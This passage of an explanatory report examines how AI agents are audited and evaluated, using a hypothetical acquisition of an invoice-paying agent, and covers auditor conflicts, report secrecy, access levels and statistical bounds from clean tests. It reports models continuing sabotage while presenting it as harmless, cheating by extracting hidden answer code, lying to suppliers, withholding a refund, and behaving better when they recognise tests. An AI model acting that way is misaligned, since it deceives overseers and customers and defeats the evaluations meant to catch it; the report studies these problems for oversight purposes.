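Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these alternatives. They say evidence on how well the alternatives work "remains limited", and cite the Gujarat experiment as the exception. They wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Illinois law and the developers' pledge to the White House still rely on developers to hire their own auditors.

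Developers would still have influence over testers if someone else paid, because they also control access to their models. Philanthropy already pays for part of the testing, but according to Brundage and colleagues, testers may still feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant had to use the auditor it was assigned.

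Smaller reforms could help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance work separate from consulting, publish their conflicts of interest and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They also cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. For Tallow Street, the fund could at least ask how much other work its consultancy does for the seller, and state in the contract that the fee is the same whether or not the deal closes.

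### When one firm sets the standard and sells the policy

AIUC combines several roles that these reforms would separate. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, quotes its chief executive, Rune Kvist, comparing its work to crash testing, where "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is independent in that it does not make the agents it examines, but it gains business when companies adopt its standard, and a stricter standard might deter some of them. Its investors also include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who could benefit if the standard required little of companies that develop language models.

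A good argument for keeping the roles together is that a firm that sees both the test results and the claims could revise its tests after each failure. Cyber insurers often could not do this because lawyers kept investigators' findings from them. Kvist says that AIUC will track what goes wrong, and that insurers can require clients to take specific precautions to be certified.

Because other insurers carry the risk, AIUC has less reason to turn away careless clients. If it earned a 15 per cent commission on a $250,000 premium and paid nothing towards claims, it would make $37,500 whether the client was careful or careless. If it instead had to pay a tenth of every claim on a $10 million policy, a careful client with a 2 per cent chance of a full loss would cost it $20,000 a year on average, and it would still make money. A careless client with a 5 per cent chance would cost it $50,000, so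 AIUC would lose money by certifying that client.

The insurers behind the policies could negotiate a term like this. They could also hire another firm to repeat a sample of AIUC's tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Either measure would reduce the conflict without splitting up the company, but wouldn't help with harms the policy excludes, because a lenient test for those harms would cost the insurers nothing.

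### What went wrong with SOC 2

Kvist also compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, the security report that many American businesses expect from their software suppliers. The supplier pays an accounting firm to examine its data safeguards and issue the report, which the supplier shows to customers. Many suppliers also use software that collects the evidence for the accountants.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has acknowledged problems with this market. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), written by one of the institute's directors, warns of firms that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, says some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms and do not apply the professional judgement the standards require. The article does not estimate how many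 reports are defective.

The institute has told the accountants who review other firms' work that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, they may compare about five files from different partners. A copied report can look convincing until someone compares it with others. Gujarat's false readings just below the limit were likewise plausible individually but not in the hundreds. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore need access to many reports, which confidentiality agreements could prevent.

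The most serious public accusations concern Delve, a startup that sells a compliance platform and told Inc. it had more than 1,000 customers (*The Delve Scandal*, 2026). In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous writer whose employer was a customer, alleges that the startup wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, that audit firms approved them with little checking, and that the platform supplied minutes for board meetings that never happened. DeepDelver says Delve denied everything when customers asked. These remain allegations, and DeepDelver worked with other dissatisfied customers.

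According to the account, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the customer threatened to choose a competitor. The customer then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it did not have time to rewrite them. It also won business with the help of a web page listing safeguards it had not put in place. If this is true, the customer got what it needed from a bad assessment, at least until the accusations became public. The businesses that relied on its claims had the most to lose, and they had not chosen the assessor.

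AIUC-1 has some protection against this because AIUC runs its own tests and its insurers would have to pay claims. But if large companies start demanding the certificate from every supplier, AIUC will attract more clients like the one in DeepDelver's account, which want the document as quickly and cheaply as possible. A competitor with an easier standard could then take business from AIUC.

### What happens to a bad finding

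Suppose the fund's consultants find that Tallow Street's agent hides mistakes, and the fund quietly drops the deal. Tallow Street then looks for another buyer without fixing the agent.

If each buyer's check has a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, and buyers who find it withdraw without telling anyone, there is an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) that one of the first three buyers will miss it and complete the purchase. If buyers shared their findings, the chance of a sale to an unsuspecting buyer would fall to 50 per cent, because later buyers would know about the fault if the first check found it. Sharing would help less if the checks tended to miss the same faults.

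The next buyer can learn some of the information through a contract. If the fund explains why it withdrew, Tallow Street's owners will know about the fault. The next buyer can then ask them to state in the contract that they know of no such behaviour, and they could not honestly sign without disclosing the fault. But a seller that expects this may ask a departing buyer not to share its findings. Tallow Street's customers may also never learn of the fault, even if the next buyer does.

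Secrecy also helps buyers recover the cost of a check. A fund that spends $200,000 on testing would be reluctant to give the results to a rival bidder for free. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models a related problem mathematically. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but do not take over the market, partly because other investors benefit from the ratings without paying.

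The problems of payment and secrecy are difficult to fix together. A company that pays for its own assessment wants to publish a good result, but it may choose a lenient assessor to get one. A buyer has more reason to want an accurate report, but also a reason to keep it private. An industry levy could avoid both problems by funding a report that everyone may use.

There are good reasons to keep some details confidential. A full report on the hidden instructions that fooled Tallow Street's agent would show thieves how to do the same. Publication could also expose trade secrets or customers' data. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest giving the full audit report to a developer's board, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. They also propose a public tracker of each developer's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

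The private contracts behind outside tests of leading models create a similar problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public sometimes does not learn who did the testing, and published reports often omit details that another expert would need to verify the results. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements, and the AI Evaluator Forum, which several testing organisations founded in December 2025, recommends standard terms. Such terms would at least let a reader see whether the developer had the power to block a bad finding.

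A law could go further and require buyers or their consultants to report serious faults to a regulator. This would protect people outside the deal but make some companies less willing to allow testing. Lower penalties for companies that find, report and promptly fix their own faults could reduce that reluctance. Reports would also have to reach an authority that could act on them, as one did in Gujarat.

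### A $1 million check and a $5 billion harm

Even a truthful, published report cannot help if nobody will pay for it. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of harm, and a $1 million check, together with the repairs it prompts, would halve that chance. The expected harm would fall from $50 million to $25 million, so society would avoid $25 million of harm on average for $1 million.

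An investor with $50 million in the company, however, would not spend $1 million on the check. Even if the disaster would wipe out the whole stake, the check reduces the investor's expected loss by only $250,000, from $500,000 to $250,000. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would not spend the $1 million either, because any harm above that limit costs it nothing.

| Who decides | Most it can lose | Expected saving from the check | Would it pay $1 million? |
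|---|---|---|---|
| An investor with a $50 million stake | $50 million | $250,000 | No |
| An insurer with a $50 million limit | $50 million | $250,000 | No |
| An insurer with a $300 million limit | $300 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| A developer with $1 billion in assets | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| Society as a whole | $5 billion | $25 million | Yes |

This check is worth buying for an insurer only if its policy limit is above $200 million. The largest policy AIUC offers is $50 million, while OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million would be enough. But if the check cost $6 million, an insurer with a $300 million limit would refuse to buy it, and so would the developer, because it can't pay damages beyond its $1 billion of assets. Society would still gain $19 million from the check.

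Investors could pool their money. A $1 million check would save twenty investors with $50 million each a total of $5 million, so it would be worth buying together. But each would prefer the others to pay, and if they all held back, the check might never be bought. The company could solve this by paying for the check itself, but that brings back the danger that it will choose a lenient examiner.

Liability could make the developer take more of the harm into account. If the developer had enough money and courts made it pay the full $5 billion, its expected saving would equal society's. But victims might be unable to prove which system harmed them, and some harms may not entitle anyone to compensation.

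Courts could also hold investors liable for more than they invested. Aran and Packin describe a 2023 class action by FTX customers against Sequoia Capital, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm. The customers allege that the investors gave the exchange credibility and either failed to investigate it properly or ignored warning signs. If an investor in the example faced a further $450 million in damages, the check would save it $2.5 million and be worth buying. Aran and Packin would still limit enforcement to fraud and gross negligence, because strict rules could make investors too cautious to fund new companies.

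All these figures are based on the assumption that the check finds the danger half the time and that the company then removes it. If the check and repairs reduced the chance of disaster by only a fiftieth, from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent, society would save $1 million on average, the same as the check costs.

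## Whether an alignment evaluation fits the conditions of a deal

Suppose the fund that wants to buy Tallow Street cares whether the agent is deceptive and will pay for an accurate answer. Its consultants still need enough access, time and expertise to test the agent, and their answer has to remain true after the next software update. Specialists who test the leading models have trouble with each of these four requirements, even though the developers invite them to do the testing.

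### What each kind of access reveals

An examiner sees at least a model's answers and actions. Reasoning traces, which a model writes before it answers, reveal more. Souly and colleagues could read the full traces of the Anthropic models they tested, but not those of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the researchers caution that they could see much less of its reasoning.

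Traces can also contradict the finished work. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a test that starts a model partway through an act of sabotage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage 7 per cent of the time. In 65 per cent of the cases where it carried on and the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning also discussed sabotage, but it presented its work as harmless. An examiner with only the outputs would have had to find the damage in the work.

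With access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, an examiner can study its internal activity as it produces an answer. In one example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and tests), a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. An examiner could tell from the outputs alone that this claim was false, but not why the model made it. Anthropic's researchers traced the claim to an answer the model had already worked out for itself, not to a plan to deceive. However, patterns associated with deception became active afterwards, which suggests that the model then recognised its statement as misleading. Tallow Street's agent also leaves out some of its mistakes, and the right fix depends on the cause.

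| Access | What an examiner can learn | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the model behaves in the situations tested | Any customer |
| Reasoning traces | Whether it mentions a test or plans to mislead | The developer and some outside evaluators |
| Versions with fewer safeguards, or permission to train the model further | Tendencies that safety training may hide | The developer and a few outside evaluators |
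| Weights and internal activity | Signs of deception or test awareness that the model does not express | The developer |
| Training records | Whether the model practised on similar tests, and what the developer rewarded | The developer |

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on outputs to detect deception. It recommends giving them everything in the table except full training records, plus any other access that the developer's own testers have. Apollo Research would gain work from this recommendation, but the results from Mythos Preview support the paper's argument.

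Ordinary customers may not even get reliable outputs. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's public model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld private questions because Anthropic would keep them for thirty days. Consultants who tested Tallow Street's agent through a similar service might unknowingly collect answers from a different model than the one that pays invoices.

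### The terms that specialist evaluators get

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. A fund therefore probably could not hire METR to examine a company it wanted to buy.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement under which OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions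 about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The main measurement failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the affected attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. A less experienced consultancy might have reported one of them without noticing the problem.

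Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR better terms in a pilot that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. They provided their most capable internal models, reasoning traces, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

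The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but they could remove their own private information or quietly withdraw before approving its use. Although METR refused payment, it was not fully independent of the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions.

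Secrecy should be easier for an acquirer to arrange, since companies already show buyers sensitive files under strict controls. METR (2026) uses similar precautions, including six levels of confidentiality and code names for unreleased models. If the target company has reasoning traces, it could put them in a data room as easily as contracts.

### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Opus 4.6 took three working days, less time than most due diligence. Anthropic gave the institute an early version to test as it wished and published the institute's summary in the system card in February 2026. The institute used the same kind of sabotage scenarios as Souly and colleagues, and compared the model with two earlier ones.

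| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The institute found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than the older models, but it was better at recognising them when asked. The institute repeated its earlier warning about hidden sabotage and added that sabotage might be extremely rare. The tests also covered a limited number of situations and only one route to harm. The institute later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

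Three days were enough because the institute had already built the scenarios and the software to run them. Apollo Research received one version of the same model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic published the system card on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo Research found no extreme misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments. It declined to give a formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence either way. Consultants would find it harder to give that answer when a deal was about to close, especially if the paying client expected a finding.

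Four weeks could therefore be enough for a fund to run an established test, but probably not to design one for an unfamiliar kind of agent. Even an established test needs experts to interpret its results, because an AI grader can raise false alarms, as one did in Souly and colleagues' study. If consultants passed these alarms to the fund unchecked, Tallow Street's owners could lose millions of dollars over a nonexistent fault.

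### What 5,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose the consultants give Tallow Street's agent 5,000 invoices and find that it handles all of them honestly. If the agent's true rate of dishonesty is p, the chance of seeing no dishonesty in 5,000 independent tests is:

(1 − p)^5,000

The consultants can find the value of p at which the chance of a perfect result is 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this value is about 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect result would occur less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.06 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound.

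The result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to 600 dishonest acts in a million uses. At the upper end, if each act concealed a mistaken payment of $2,000, customers would lose $1.2 million. To lower the bound to one in a million, the consultants would need about three million clean tests.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. UK AISI's newer suite has 297 scenarios. Running each one 17 times would produce 5,049 results, but if a model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information and the bound would be 3/297, or about 1 per cent. That allows about 10,000 failures in a million uses. A buyer should therefore ask how many different situations the consultants tried, not just how many tests they ran.

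The tests must also resemble real use. AIUC's 5,000 simulated attacks on ElevenLabs' agents were deliberately difficult, so they can reveal weaknesses but not the failure rate on ordinary calls. Anthropic came closer to a representative sample when it reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests from its own staff with Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage. If the requests were independent and the checks caught every case, the upper bound on the sabotage rate would be about 0.033 per cent. If the checks caught only half the cases, the bound would double.

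### Why the bound fails when a model recognises a test

The bound applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there as in tests. Suppose instead that it hides 5 per cent of its mistakes in real use but reports all of them when it recognises a test. If it recognised every test, it would pass all 5,000, and it would still pass if there were five million.

If the agent recognised only some of the tests, the consultants could still calculate a bound from the rest alone, assuming that those resembled real use and that the agent was always honest in the tests it recognised.

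| Tests the agent recognises | Informative tests | Upper bound on dishonesty in real use | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 45.5% | 2,725 | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| 99% | 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| All | 0 | None | No limit |

The second row uses the rate at which Opus 4.6 recognised a single conversation as an evaluation. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, and may not act differently even if it does. The consultants would rarely know which tests the agent had recognised, so in practice they could not choose the right row.

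Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model o3's reasoning traces, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. So o3 behaved better when it thought it might be in a test, though it still misbehaved often enough for a tester to notice. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

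A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which Apollo Research cites, found internal signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8 per cent. UK AISI found that all the models in its latest study, including Mythos Preview, could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than the previous version. The newer model may notice fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of those it notices.

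Clean results from advanced models are hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour and would probably catch something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, includes two separate claims. The first is that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. The second is that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. More tests that find no misalignment can strengthen the first claim, but the second requires evidence about the model's abilities. A buyer who receives only a pass rate has no evidence for the second claim.

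### How long a result lasts

Even a reliable result may soon describe an old model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its tests of five successive OpenAI models between December 2025 and July 2026. The models came out four to eleven weeks apart. At that pace, a fund that owned Tallow Street for five years would see about 35 new models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

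Evaluators can sometimes reuse earlier conclusions when a model is updated. METR applied its conclusions about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement and saw no changes critical to the risk in its design, training incentives or powers. Consultants could treat a minor update to Tallow Street's language model in the same way if its developer explained what had changed, since a new version number alone would not show whether the update was minor.

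New information can also change an assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". Anthropic later gave Fable 5.1 a higher risk rating, "low", citing greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. A buyer that had relied on the earlier rating would have wanted to know about those incidents even if it kept using Fable 5.

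After the deal closed, the fund would have to rerun the tests itself whenever the model changed, so the consultants' test files might be more useful to it than their report.

### Testing Tallow Street and testing a developer

The consultants can test most of what Tallow Street built. They can check whether the agent obeys its payment limit, whether it can edit its own log, and whether it reports mistakes to customers. They can also inspect the internals of the fraud-detection model that Tallow Street trained, though that model only scores invoices and has little opportunity to scheme. But they cannot study the internal activity of the rented language model, and Tallow Street has no power to give them permission. They could study it if Tallow Street instead ran a model whose weights anyone could download.

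Tallow Street's agent does routine work, which should make it easier to test than an AI research assistant. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by artificial surroundings, such as software that gives implausible replies, from suspicion caused by the task itself. They largely fixed the surroundings, but the sabotage tasks still looked like tests. Paying an invoice is ordinary work for Tallow Street's agent, so if the consultants copied real invoices, supplier records and software responses, the agent would have few clues that it was being tested.

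Testers could also use an ordinary business goal as the temptation. The company Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 by having it run a simulated vending machine business and telling it that it would be judged only on its final bank balance. Anthropic reports that the model lied to suppliers and withheld a $3.50 refund it had promised a customer because "every dollar counts". Andon Labs was mainly measuring business ability, but the test uncovered dishonesty that a buyer would want to know about. For Tallow Street's agent, a strict limit on its error rate could provide the temptation.

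A company that develops its own model could allow a much deeper examination, because it holds the weights, the training records and versions of the model without safeguards. An acquirer would own all of this after the sale, so the seller has less reason to refuse access beforehand. Apollo Research suggests isolated testing environments to protect trade secrets, but says somebody still has to build the infrastructure. The buyer would also need specialists who can interpret a model's internal activity, whom an ordinary technology consultancy may not employ.

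Few investors could demand such access from a leading developer. Someone who put $50 million into a company worth $1 trillion would own 0.005 per cent of it, and the company could easily find another investor. The four developers in METR's pilot took part voluntarily and could leave without explanation. Most investors can realistically only read what others have found, preferably in an audit with a stated AI Assurance Level.

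### What buyers could standardise now

A buyer could start by asking for the same documents in every deal. These would identify the exact model version, the outsiders who tested it, how much access and time they had, the limits they stated and whether the developer could block publication. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, is an example of what an outsider can do with documents alone. Simula's researchers compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with OpenAI's and Google's. They assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was, not whether the models were safe.

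Tests of an agent's honesty in its normal work are also ready for wider use. Souly and colleagues built their tests on Petri, which is open source, so a consultancy could also build on it. It would still have to adapt the simulation to each product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Souly and colleagues' customised version less test-like than the original 74 per cent of the time.

Buyers could also agree on how consultants report the results. A useful report on Tallow Street would give:

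- the number of different situations, and how often the consultants repeated each one
- every confirmed failure, and how many of the AI grader's flags a person checked
- the upper bound on the failure rate, with the assumptions behind it
- how often the model mentioned a test, and whether the consultants could read its reasoning
- the changes to the model or product that would require a new test

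This would let a fund compare two consultancies' offers on more than price. It would also make a contract term about models that behave differently when tested more concrete, since both sides could agree in advance which tests to run. They would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable, which depends on what the agent can do and who would bear the losses.

Ruling out hidden misalignment is still a research problem. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model recognizes a test without saying so, or to show that a model with no visible bad aims has no hidden ones. UK AISI does not yet know whether a model that continues sabotage that someone else began is more likely to start its own. According to METR, ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule out that a model has simply become better at evading its developer's monitoring. Ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's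 internal systems, which the buyer of a company like Tallow Street cannot obtain.
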